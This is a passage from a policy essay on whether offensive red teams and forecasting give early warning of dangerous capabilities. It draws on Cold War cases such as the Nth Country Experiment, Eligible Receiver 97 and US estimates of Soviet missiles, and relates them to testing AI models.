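Forecasters can at least make better use of test results once they have them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, participants' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This agreement gives officials a clearer message to act on, though it doesn't mean the estimates are accurate.

### Spending on the response

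Other critics would accept that offensive units produce good warnings but would still spend any additional money elsewhere. The American political scientist Richard Betts made the classic argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), an article about why governments fail to foresee attacks and misjudge wars. Betts argued that in the best-known failures, the leaders who received the reports made the decisive mistake most often, analysts occasionally, and the people who gathered the information seldom. Evidence before a surprise attack is usually ambiguous, and leaders interpret it in light of policies they have already chosen. They are also busy, and a report that turns out to be vital can look much like the others they receive.

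Betts doubted that reorganizing intelligence agencies would do much good, because each remedy creates problems of its own. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders spend heavily on threats that never arrive, may provoke the enemy and eventually stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the accepted view, colleagues come to treat the objections as a formality. An offensive unit runs both risks, because its job is to find the worst an attacker could do. Betts concluded that some failures are inevitable and that leaders should make policy with that in mind.

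Applied to AI, this argument suggests that society should prepare for surprise instead of trying to get ever better warning. General resilience means defences that work against many attacks, whoever carries them out and whenever they come. Examples include installing software updates quickly, keeping backups where intruders can't reach them, and having DNA manufacturers check what their customers order. Most computer owners hit by WannaCry could have protected themselves without better warning by installing a fix that Microsoft had already issued.

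The experts in the virology study also gave this view some support. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert thought compulsory checks on DNA orders, together with tighter safeguards on AI models, would bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to about 0.4%. DNA checks would have helped whether models matched the virologists in 2025 or 2035, so the forecasters' large error about the date would have mattered much less.

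Whether the argument holds depends on how often the unit already finds dangerous capabilities. If each of the five steps from discovery to a timely defence succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. A unit that never missed a capability would raise that to 41%, while raising belief, action and timeliness to 95% each would raise it to 55%. But if the unit finds only 20% of dangerous capabilities and the other steps stay at 80%, the chain succeeds 8% of the time. Raising belief, action and timeliness to 95% then brings that to only 14%, while raising discovery to 80% brings it to 33%.

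#### The reply: leaders need something to act on

Betts wrote about cases in which governments usually had the evidence. An army preparing to invade moves troops and sends messages, and somebody collects signs of it whether or not leaders pay attention. A new AI capability may leave no sign until someone runs the right test, so the discovery step could be much weaker for AI than it was for the wars Betts studied. Famous failures are also a biased sample, because a successful warning may prevent the event that would have made it famous.

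Resilience programmes also need guidance on what to protect, because nobody can protect everything at once and some defences are too specific for a general programme to include. Backups and fast updates, for example, would not have revealed the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

Offensive units also do not really compete with defences for money, at least at present. The American government's testing body has a small budget, which would not go far if it were spread over a country's hospitals, banks and water companies. Senior officials' attention is scarcer than money. An offensive unit that sends them a warning every week could leave them with too little attention for its one important warning, and that is a better reason than cost to limit how often it warns them.

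### Where the predictions differ

These positions overlap a good deal, and a sensible government would use all of them. But they differ on some questions that future events could settle.

If offensive units deserve the central role, laboratories should demonstrate most serious new kinds of misuse before attackers use them, and early enough to prepare a defence. People who prefer to monitor attackers expect most harm to come from older or cheaper models, used in ways that testers had not ranked as especially dangerous. They must also expect the first cases of each new kind of attack to be small enough to learn from. Supporters of offensive units deny that first cases will be this small, especially in biology.

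People who favour outside forecasts should expect few surprises from laboratory results. An evaluator could test this by asking forecasters to predict each result before publishing it. If the forecasts were usually close, the unit would be adding precision but not much warning. Forecasts of the 2025 virology test result would have been badly wrong. According to Todd, extending the recent trend would have beaten most human judgement since then.

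The argument from response predicts that earlier and more accurate warnings will hardly reduce the damage. Organizations that received the same warning on the same day should suffer very different losses, depending on how fast they can act. Well-prepared organizations should do about as well without the warning as with it. If warned organizations clearly do better than unwarned ones with equal general defences, the warning itself was worth paying for.

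## What earlier red teams and weapon-building experiments found

For decades, the American military has paid people to imitate its enemies, and that history can help test the claim that imitators see threats first. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined this practice in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board wanted the Pentagon to use red teams more, but its chairman conceded that their record there was "mixed at best".

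The board's definition of a red team included devil's advocates and panels of senior advisers, but offensive units are closer to what it called surrogate adversaries. The board wrote that such a team may try to guess what its sponsor wants to hear, work so far from the people in charge that nobody acts on its findings, or assume that the enemy thinks just as its members do. People who had served on red teams also told the board that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective.

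### What a small team could build

In the early 1960s American officials worried about which countries would get nuclear weapons after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. They called this the Nth country problem. In spring 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a small country could design a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed the experiment's history.

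Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reaction could give away an answer. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but the physicists took until the end of 1965 to finish a first complete design and another year for the final one. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, eventually told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

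The result is less alarming than it sounds. All three men ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also only had to design a bomb, whereas a country building one would have needed plants to produce the nuclear material, costing about $60 million, and several hundred people to run them. The men passed over a quicker route partly because they found the harder one more interesting, and two reviewers pointed out that a government might care more about getting a bomb soon.

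China tested its first bomb within months of the start of the experiment, and India tested one in 1974. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 by the 1970s. The experiment showed that keeping the design secret was a weak barrier. The difficulty of getting the material turned out to be a much stronger one. RAND and the National Planning Association, a research group, had already published studies of the Nth country problem in 1960, before the experiment began, and the physicists used the association's study as a source.

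Nearly 30 years later the Pentagon used a similar method on missile defence. Attackers can use countermeasures such as decoys to try to get missiles past a defence. Americans had studied these since the early 1950s, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, but in 1992 a Defense Science Board task force worried that planners were neglecting the simple ones. The organization developing the missile defence system responded by setting up the Countermeasures Hands-On Program at an air force base in New Mexico.

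Each of the program's missions brought together about half a dozen young officers and civilian officials with recent engineering degrees. They had no special knowledge of countermeasures and no classified information about the system they were trying to beat. They designed countermeasures, and often built them, using commercial software and electronics and ordinary machine tools. By 2003 the program had completed more than a dozen missions, and several of the devices had worked in flight tests. Even so, the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the program had much effect on missile defence, and it named no adversary that had built the same devices.

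The board's account of other red teams in missile defence suggests a reason. Engineers designed the system against threats that intelligence agencies had reported and used the threats that red teams invented only to evaluate it, so the invented threats seldom changed the design. A 1998 commission on the missile threat, which Congress created and former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld chaired, had perhaps the greatest effect of any outside team on how officials managed the program, although it built nothing.

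Project Bacchus was one of the secret projects behind the 2001 dispute over the biological weapons treaty. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), the newspaper report that revealed them, explained that the projects copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to create a biological arsenal.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, ran Bacchus. In AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001), agency officials said they wanted to know how difficult and costly it would be to set up a small germ factory. They then tested whether the factory gave off "signatures" that outsiders could detect. Zelikow and colleagues make a very similar argument, that people who build a weapon learn which signs would reveal someone else's. Results that helped intelligence agencies find such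 a factory would also help people hide one, which is a good reason to keep them secret.

According to GlobalSecurity's *Nevada Test Site*, Project Bacchus began in 1997, and the team used cheap, commercially available equipment to make a small quantity of a harmless substitute for anthrax. The team worked in an abandoned building in a closed part of the government's nuclear test site, which the agency chose for its security. Bacchus was therefore a reasonable test of cost and physical traces, but it did little to test whether a group could stay hidden in an ordinary town, where neighbours, landlords or the police might become curious.

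*Bioterror*, a review of a book by Miller, Engelberg and Broad, describes how a small group had already attacked people with germs in 1984, by contaminating salad bars in an Oregon town. In autumn 2001, weeks after the newspaper revealed Bacchus, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the army's own biodefence laboratory, where an employee would not have needed a secret factory to get anthrax, but some scientists doubt the FBI's conclusion.

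### What physics would allow

The US Navy put far fewer limits on the people who imitated its enemy. An SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles, and it deters an attack only if the enemy cannot find it. In the late 1960s, Defense Science Board advisers concluded that the United States did not know enough to judge whether the Soviet Union could find American SSBNs. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, proposed a separate program to find out, and in 1969 the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University formed a team for what became the SSBN Security Program.

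Holmboe and Seymour quote Foster's reasons for keeping the program separate from the Navy's work on hunting Soviet submarines in *APL's Submarine Security Program*. The technologies were similar, but Foster feared that people who worked on both problems would drift towards one and neglect the other. The team was told to spend what it needed and to investigate what the laws of physics permitted, regardless of what intelligence agencies had seen the Soviets do.

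For each possible way of finding a submarine, the team worked out what it did not know, built models and usually went to sea to take measurements. If the method could not work, the team wrote up the result and stopped, but if it might work, they looked for a countermeasure. Rear Admiral Robert Wertheim, who directed the Navy office in charge during the 1970s, said the team did this testing because "in the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat."

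*SSBN Security*, by Rozmus, a founding member of the program, reports that it found potential weaknesses in the noise the submarines made, in how crews used their periscopes and in what the submarines left in their wake. In each case the Navy changed its equipment or tactics. In 1985 and 1986 the program studied a long conventional war for the first time. It had previously assumed that a war would start with a sudden nuclear strike. The study found serious weaknesses in how the submarines would operate, and the Navy began practising resupply and crew changes away from the submarines' home port. A former crew member of the USS Georgia describes the first such exercise in The War Horse.

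The Soviets wanted to find these submarines. CIA's *The Soviet Attack Submarine Force* (1971) counted about 280 attack submarines, which were the Soviet Union's main force against American missile submarines. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020), which draws on a declassified CIA report about how the Soviets tracked submarines without sonar, says one Soviet boat followed an American missile submarine for six days. International Business Times UK reports that the Soviets had a device for detecting wakes. Following one submarine for six days falls far short of threatening the whole fleet, but the method matches one of the weaknesses on Rozmus's list. Of the findings in these five cases, this comes closest to a technical threat that the imitators identified and the enemy then used. However, Rozmus does not date the finding, so the Soviets may have found this weakness first.

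The program also had a serious miss. Rozmus admits that it "completely overlooked" the damage a spy could do, although John Walker, who sold Navy secrets to the Soviets, had spent three years in the submarine operations centre at Norfolk, Virginia. The team was looking for what physics allowed, so it didn't consider that a spy could read the submarines' secret operating plans. The Navy has kept the program going. In its February 2015 budget request, U.S. Navy's *SSBN Security Tech Program* (2015), it asked for $46.5 million for the following year.

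### The exercise and the real intruders

In June 1997 the Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff directed an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, the first large test of how the military would respond to an attack on its information systems. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) describes how an NSA team played North Korea, Iran and Cuba, which in the scenario were trying to force Washington to change its policies. The team could use only off-the-shelf equipment and hacking tools commonly available on the internet. It simulated attacks on power and telephone systems but actually broke into military computers.

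The exercise lasted five days. SC Magazine, summarizing a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that the team got into the military's national command centre on the first day and the Defense Department's entire network within four days. Many systems needed no password or had a very simple one. Keith Abernethy, the team's chief targeting officer, later said that the team had used only about 30% of what it could have.

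The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* shows that the exercise revealed three problems: no organization existed to coordinate the defence, the military could hardly detect an attack, and it was very difficult to work out who was behind one. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* lists more red teams among the next steps, to check whether the solutions worked.

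On 1 February 1998, less than eight months after the exercise, real intruders began breaking into military computers through a well-known flaw in an operating system. The United States was preparing for possible operations in the Gulf, and officials had to consider whether this was the start of a coordinated attack. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California, one of whom explained, "We did it for the power". They may have had help from a foreign mentor, and Israeli police arrested a suspect in March.

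The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the intrusions confirmed the exercise's findings. That was true of the findings about the defences, but the attackers were different from those the exercise had portrayed. The NSA team had imitated hostile governments with political demands, while the first attackers to confirm its findings were teenagers showing off.

In December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks, and this became part of Cyber Command after several reorganizations. If the task force counts as the defence, the usable lead time was L = 8 − 18 = −10 months, because the first intrusion came about eight months after the warning and the defence took about 18 months. The warning was accurate and the right people heard it, but it came too late for them to have the defence ready before the first attack. The boys did no serious damage. Martelle credits the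 exercise with leading directly to the task force, though nobody can know how long the Pentagon would have taken without the shock of the real intrusions.

### Realistic limits and powerful sponsors

Most of these teams worked under limits that matched a fairly weak adversary. Their successes were hard to dismiss, because if a few recent graduates can build something without secret information, a determined government probably can too. A failure would have meant much less, since a more capable team might have succeeded. The SSBN Security Program's team, by contrast, had generous funding and detailed knowledge of the submarines. If that team could not make a detection method work, the Soviets probably couldn't either, but if it succeeded, the Soviets might still have lacked the means to copy it.

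Realistic limits on a team's tools also delay its warning. A team that uses only what anybody can buy will find threats that already exist, and an enemy with the same tools could have attacked while Eligible Receiver was still under way. In these cases the teams mostly confirmed and measured dangers that others had already raised. That was still useful, because officials who had ignored a general warning found it harder to ignore an intruder in their own command centre. The Navy's program had a better chance of getting ahead of the enemy because it studied methods nobody had yet used. Teams that test AI models before release have a similar advantage.

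The sponsor's power mattered at least as much as the team's skill. The Defense Science Board attributed the Navy program's long life partly to stable funding, access to the details of the submarines and freedom to criticize. The program also answered to a senior official outside the submarine program who could order changes. The head of the armed forces had directed Eligible Receiver. By contrast, the young engineers who beat missile defences worked for the organization building them, much like a red team inside an AI company. After the Nth Country Experiment, Dobson and Selden briefed government agencies on their work. The National Security Archive lists the CIA and the State Department among their audiences, but lists no policy that changed as a result.

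A handful of cases cannot prove that a powerful sponsor makes a team succeed. Powerful sponsors may choose to back teams whose subjects already worry people, and the survival of missile submarines was among the most worrying subjects of the Cold War.

### Which units history remembers

The larger problem is that these five cases are not a fair sample. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from people who took part. Holmboe and Seymour wrote about the Navy's program in their own laboratory's journal, and Holmboe had directed the program there. Michael Sare, who led the NSA team in Eligible Receiver, campaigned with Abernethy to declassify the records, with help from the first commander of the task force that followed the exercise. John Foster, who had proposed the Navy's program in 1968, sat on the task force that praised it in 2003. These accounts may well be honest, and Rozmus volunteered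 the mistake about Walker. But exercises that found nothing are less likely to become public, because few people will spend years trying to declassify them.

This can badly distort the record. Suppose 20 of 100 secret units gave accurate early warnings. If the public eventually learns about 80% of those 20 but only 5% of the other 80, it will hear of 16 successes and four failures. Offensive units will seem to have an 80% success rate when the true rate is 20%.

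Some failures of red teams and war games are well known. The Defense Science Board describes the Japanese navy's war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the presiding admiral overruled the umpires when their decisions hurt the Japanese side. Somebody asked what the Japanese carriers would do if American carriers appeared on their flank, and the reply was vague. American carriers did appear there in the battle. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 exercise, the enemy side was promised some freedom to act, but the exercise followed a script. Officials ignored an aviation red team before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 1976 a panel called Team B exaggerated Soviet strength.

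Failures like Midway are famous because a disaster followed. Historians have little reason to look for a warning of an attack that never came, so false alarms are probably the hardest results to find. The units' own measures of success don't help much in identifying them. The Air Force's red team counted it as a success when its data changed a development plan or a purchase, so a false alarm that led the Air Force to redesign an aircraft would qualify.

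Secrecy can hide successes too. The Energy Department removed the main conclusions of the Nth Country Experiment from the declassified report, and the Navy has good reason not to disclose weaknesses it found and fixed. So the true record could be better than the public one, though the way these stories came out suggests it is worse.

To settle the point, historians would need a complete list of what one unit investigated, including the dead ends. For each item, they would need to know when the unit found it, what intelligence agencies believed at the time, who received the warning and what they did about it. They could then compare the list with the adversary's archives to see what it built and when. The Navy's program is a good candidate because its staff documented the methods they rejected as well as those they countered, and its main adversary no longer exists. Even then, if the Soviets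 never exploited a weakness, the warning could have been a false alarm, or the Navy may have fixed the weakness in time. The clearest evidence would come from weaknesses that the program reported and the Navy was slow to fix.

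## How well military estimates and net assessment foresaw rivals' capabilities

Historians have a nearly complete record of American intelligence estimates of Soviet weapons, including the bad ones, but lack a comparable record for red teams. Analysts wrote down dates and numbers in advance, agencies that disagreed put their own figures in footnotes, and most of the true figures have since become public. The United States also knew what was technically possible, because it had usually built the same kind of weapon or was building it. The estimates are therefore a fair test of whether such knowledge lets an organization predict what a rival will have, and when.

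### The Soviet atomic bomb

In 1946 no country knew more about making an atomic bomb than the United States, yet the first Soviet bomb came earlier than American analysts predicted. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Burr (2009) found that analysts gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three weeks after the test and just before President Truman announced it.

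The CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", but he was counting from mid-1950. The error was nearly four years when measured from the most probable date. A forecaster who gives two dates can later cite whichever was closer.

The analysts expected a long delay mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's rich ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. But a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for that much calcium of such purity was making uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. Steury reports that the calcium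 was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

In June 1947 the analysts set this evidence aside because they believed the Soviets could not have had enough ore to match it. They assumed that the Soviet project had at most a small trial reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit".

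The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first test. The Soviets started their first reactor in December 1946, so the same timetable would have put their test in July 1949, a month before it happened. The match is partly luck, since poor ore slowed the Soviets down while spying saved them a year or two. Steury thinks the timetable was a poor guide because it left out what the Soviets gained from spies, from captured German scientists and from knowing that a bomb would work. Still, it was more accurate than the analysts' beliefs about how far along the Soviets were. The analysts had good evidence of Soviet progress but trusted the geology more.

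The United States did learn of the test quickly. Some officials had refused to rely on the forecasts, and by spring 1949 the Air Force was flying regular patrols with filters to catch radioactive dust. On 3 September one of these aircraft picked up traces of the explosion. This detection was the system's 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had natural causes.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and that October it launched the first satellite. Garthoff reports in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in December, US intelligence agencies forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The actual number was four. The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next few years, but by 1960 they disagreed openly about how much to lower them.

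| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Army and Navy | CIA or majority | Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | mid-to-late 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
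| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The August 1960 figures for mid-1963 are from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which reprints the estimate, and those for mid-1961 are from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*. The June 1961 forecasts and the actual numbers are from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The September forecasts are from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

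The lowest forecast made in August 1960 for the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles the following summer was about 12 times too high, and the highest was 50 times too high. The United States had more of these missiles than the Soviet Union, although American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

The analysts had very little evidence. Bird and Bird describe a working group that checked about 95 suspected launch sites in 1960 and could confirm only the test range. A CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the country. The Army objected in a footnote that the lack of evidence was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to estimates that were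 too high. The Army was right, although its own figure was also much too high.

American analysts also misunderstood what the Soviet leaders wanted. The first Soviet ICBM flew well, but it was enormous, could not hold its fuel for long and needed huge launch facilities. Around 1958 the leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller missile. The analysts saw that tests of the large missile were continuing and assumed that mass deployment would follow. The Air Force assumed that the Soviets aimed for military superiority and worked out how many missiles they would need to achieve it.

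Meanwhile the Soviets were building large numbers of shorter-range missiles, and by September 1961 they had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for them, mostly aimed at Europe. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the difference to history. Americans feared a nuclear Pearl Harbor, while the Soviets remembered the German invasion of 1941 and concentrated on threats near their own borders.

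The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* blames much of the missile gap scare on confusing possible numbers with probable ones. Analysts had estimated how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, and the public took this as the number they would deploy. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the newest estimate gave the probable number instead. The change did not help much, because the agencies had no evidence from which to work out the probable number, and they still expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961.

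Satellites and a spy supplied that evidence. In August 1960 a single American satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the spy-plane flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and Britain, reported that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. By September 1961 the analysts could see launch sites under construction, and they knew a site took more than 18 months to finish. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. They declined to give a number for any later date.

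### The opposite error

That caution was sensible, because forecasts for the later 1960s were too low. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers in the middle of the decade, according to Garthoff. CIA analysts wrote in *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) that they did not believe the Soviet Union aimed to match American numbers. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a later intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. The United States had 1,054. In June 1961 the Air Force had forecast up to 1,450 Soviet launchers for 1966, a number the Soviets reached in 1971.

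In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that the United States always exaggerated Soviet strength. He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet long-range missile and bomber numbers that defence secretaries had published since 1962. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure, and the Soviets deployed more than the high figure in 42 cases.

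A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that over the previous 20 years the Soviet threat had hardly ever exceeded the official worst case. The two disagreed partly because Wohlstetter's sample begins just after the missile gap ended, so it leaves out the largest overestimates. It also leaves out the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when analysts forecast 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers and the Soviets never had more than about 150, plus some 50 tanker versions. The errors in the 51 forecasts are also not independent, because analysts who wrongly thought in 1965 that the Soviets would settle for a smaller force were likely to think so again in 1966 and 1967.

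Wohlstetter was nevertheless right that the agencies did not always err in the same direction. By the mid-1960s they had good photographs and could count launchers accurately, but they could not tell how many the Soviet leaders meant to build. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes them as struggling for most of the decade to find a way to judge this. In the 1970s some of them overestimated again. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites projections of up to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but the true number was less than half that.

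### The germ-weapons programme

Satellite photographs were much less help with biological weapons, because a factory for growing dangerous bacteria looks a lot like one for making vaccines. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug-making organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and Western scientists argued for years over whether to believe it.

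American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme and said so in public, but they did not know how big it was. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large network of laboratories and factories whose work included weapons based on plague. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet official who had believed that the Americans had such a programme too, defected in 1992 and put the total workforce in the tens of thousands.

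Lack of data explains much of this failure, since the West had no well-placed source inside the programme before Pasechnik. But the Sverdlovsk leak had given a strong hint ten years earlier. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought them of little use to a country with nuclear ones, and many in the West assumed the Soviets had reached the same conclusion. Alibek, on the Soviet side, had made the opposite mistake and assumed the Americans had kept theirs.

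The Soviet biological weapons program is a difficult case for the idea that offensive units give early warning. The Americans had spent more than 25 years making and testing biological weapons, so they knew what was possible, but they did not foresee from that experience that the Soviets would put tens of thousands of people to work on them. Their own decision to stop may even have made them slower to suspect it.

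### The Office of Net Assessment

In 1973 the Pentagon created a small Office of Net Assessment to study rivals. Net assessment is the long-range comparison of rivals' strengths and weaknesses, including how each would respond to the other. Andrew Marshall, an economist from RAND, ran the office until he retired in 2015.

While an ordinary estimate might count Soviet submarines, Marshall's staff would compare them with the American forces meant to fight them and follow the trends on both sides over a decade or more. They would look at training, maintenance and tactics as well as equipment. They also tried to work out how Soviet officers themselves judged the balance, since a Soviet decision to attack would depend on that judgment. Then they looked for lasting differences between the two sides that the United States could use.

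The Soviet Union feared air attack and spent heavily on defending its very long borders against bombers. Marshall's office pointed out that by keeping a bomber force, the United States could encourage the Soviets to keep spending money on air defence that they might otherwise have spent on offensive weapons.

This approach addresses a fault that Garthoff finds in the early Cold War estimates. Analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and hardly ever considered that the Soviets might be responding to American actions. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a retired American general and the head of a security institute add that Marshall worried most about misjudging how well one's own institution could adapt to a change already under way.

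Marshall had good reasons to avoid predictions such as "200 missiles by 1963". At RAND he had come to see a rival government as a set of large organizations with their own habits and budgets, whose decisions nobody could work out from strategy alone. A rival's future forces also depend on what one's own side does next, which the office's work was meant to help the defence secretary decide. The office therefore described the competition and usually left recommendations to others. But outsiders can rarely judge the accuracy of its work, because most of it is secret and an assessment without dates or probabilities is hard to prove wrong.

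Its best-known public assessment, *The Military-Technical Revolution*, shows both sides of this. Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on Marshall's staff, wrote it in 1992, the year after American guided bombs helped defeat Iraq in the Gulf War. He argued that combining sensors, computer networks and accurate long-range weapons would transform war, but that the change was only beginning. Armed forces would gain the full benefit only if they reorganized and found new ways to fight. Other countries would eventually get such weapons and could use them against the ports, airfields and ships that American forces depended on.

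Later wars mostly support these claims. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American-led aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War, and about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Baghdad fell within three weeks of that invasion. In Ukraine, both armies have reorganized around drones that find targets and direct fire within minutes. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used drones and missiles to drive much commercial shipping away from the Red Sea.

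But the assessment concentrated on advanced armed forces, and it was a poor guide to the years after Baghdad fell. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) judge in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that home-made roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan arguably prolonged America's involvement by years. They add that many of the drones in Ukraine began as cheap camera drones for hobbyists. Krepinevich foresaw accurate strikes guided by a network of sensors, but he did not foresee that small units would be able to buy the parts in a shop.

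The assessment's timing is harder to judge. The change took ten to 30 years, depending on which war one counts, and the assessment would have looked about equally good at either end of that range. A general who read it in 1992 would have learned what to prepare for but not how soon.

In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to close its Office of Net Assessment and move the staff to other jobs. He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's new priorities.

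### From one rival to thousands

Some of the old mistakes have recurred with AI almost unchanged. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the Chinese model DeepSeek as a strategic shock in 2025, because American policymakers had assumed China could not produce competitive AI at scale. American limits on sales of advanced chips had encouraged that belief, much as control of rich uranium ore had encouraged a similar belief in the 1940s. In both cases, a real shortage led people to underestimate how well a rival could work around it.

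A commercial AI model can spread faster and less visibly than a missile force grows. The accurate forecast of September 1961 depended on launch sites that took more than 18 months to build and that satellites could photograph. On one of AISI's tests, open-weight models caught up with the leading closed models within months, and people can download open-weight models without building anything a satellite could see.

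Analysts do, however, have far better evidence of what a commercial AI model can do than the CIA had about Soviet missiles, whose qualities it had to infer from radar, intercepted signals and a few photographs. A testing team can run the model itself as often as it likes.

How well a capability predicts use also depends on how many actors have it. Most of the errors about missiles concerned a single leadership, which could decide to wait. But a new model might give 1,000 criminal groups the means to carry out some attack. If each group independently had a 1% chance of trying it within a year, the chance of at least one attempt would be more than 99.9%, and the expected number of groups trying would be ten. If only one government had the means and the same 1% chance of using them, there would be a 99% chance of no attempt. For crimes that many people want to commit, then, capability should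 be a better guide to first use than it was for Soviet missiles.

However, the groups' decisions are not really independent. If older methods still pay well, or if the new one is hard to set up, all 1,000 may have the same reason not to use it, as the Soviet leaders did with their first ICBM. The calculation is also little help with attacks that very few people want to carry out, since a forecaster would again have to judge the intentions of a handful of groups.

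State programmes that never release their models remain much closer to the Cold War cases. Foreign testers would have no model to run, so analysts would again depend on indirect signs and the occasional defector. They would also have to decide how much to trust a report that contradicts what they think the country can do.

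## Organizational biases and the direction of error

American estimates of Soviet weapons were too high in some years and too low in others, and the organizations that produced the estimates contributed to the errors. In December 1960 the head of Air Force intelligence warned that within 24 months the Soviet Union might make the United States choose between war and backing down. Garthoff points out that such a crisis did occur, over Cuba, but it arose from Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union backed down. The Air Force, which would get many of the bombers and missiles that such a threat seemed to require, repeated its objections to the joint estimates for most of the next 30 years. The CIA did not buy bombers, and Garthoff, who once worked there, thinks institutional interest influenced it least.

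### A team with one side to argue

By the mid-1970s many officials had the opposite complaint, because the CIA's forecasts in the 1960s had been much too low. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a second opinion. One of its members was John Foster, who had earlier proposed the Navy's submarine program. William Colby, the director of the CIA, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside groups, together called Team B, studied the same secret data as the government's analysts. Two looked at air defence and missile accuracy. The third, which became famous, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and looked at what Soviet leaders wanted.

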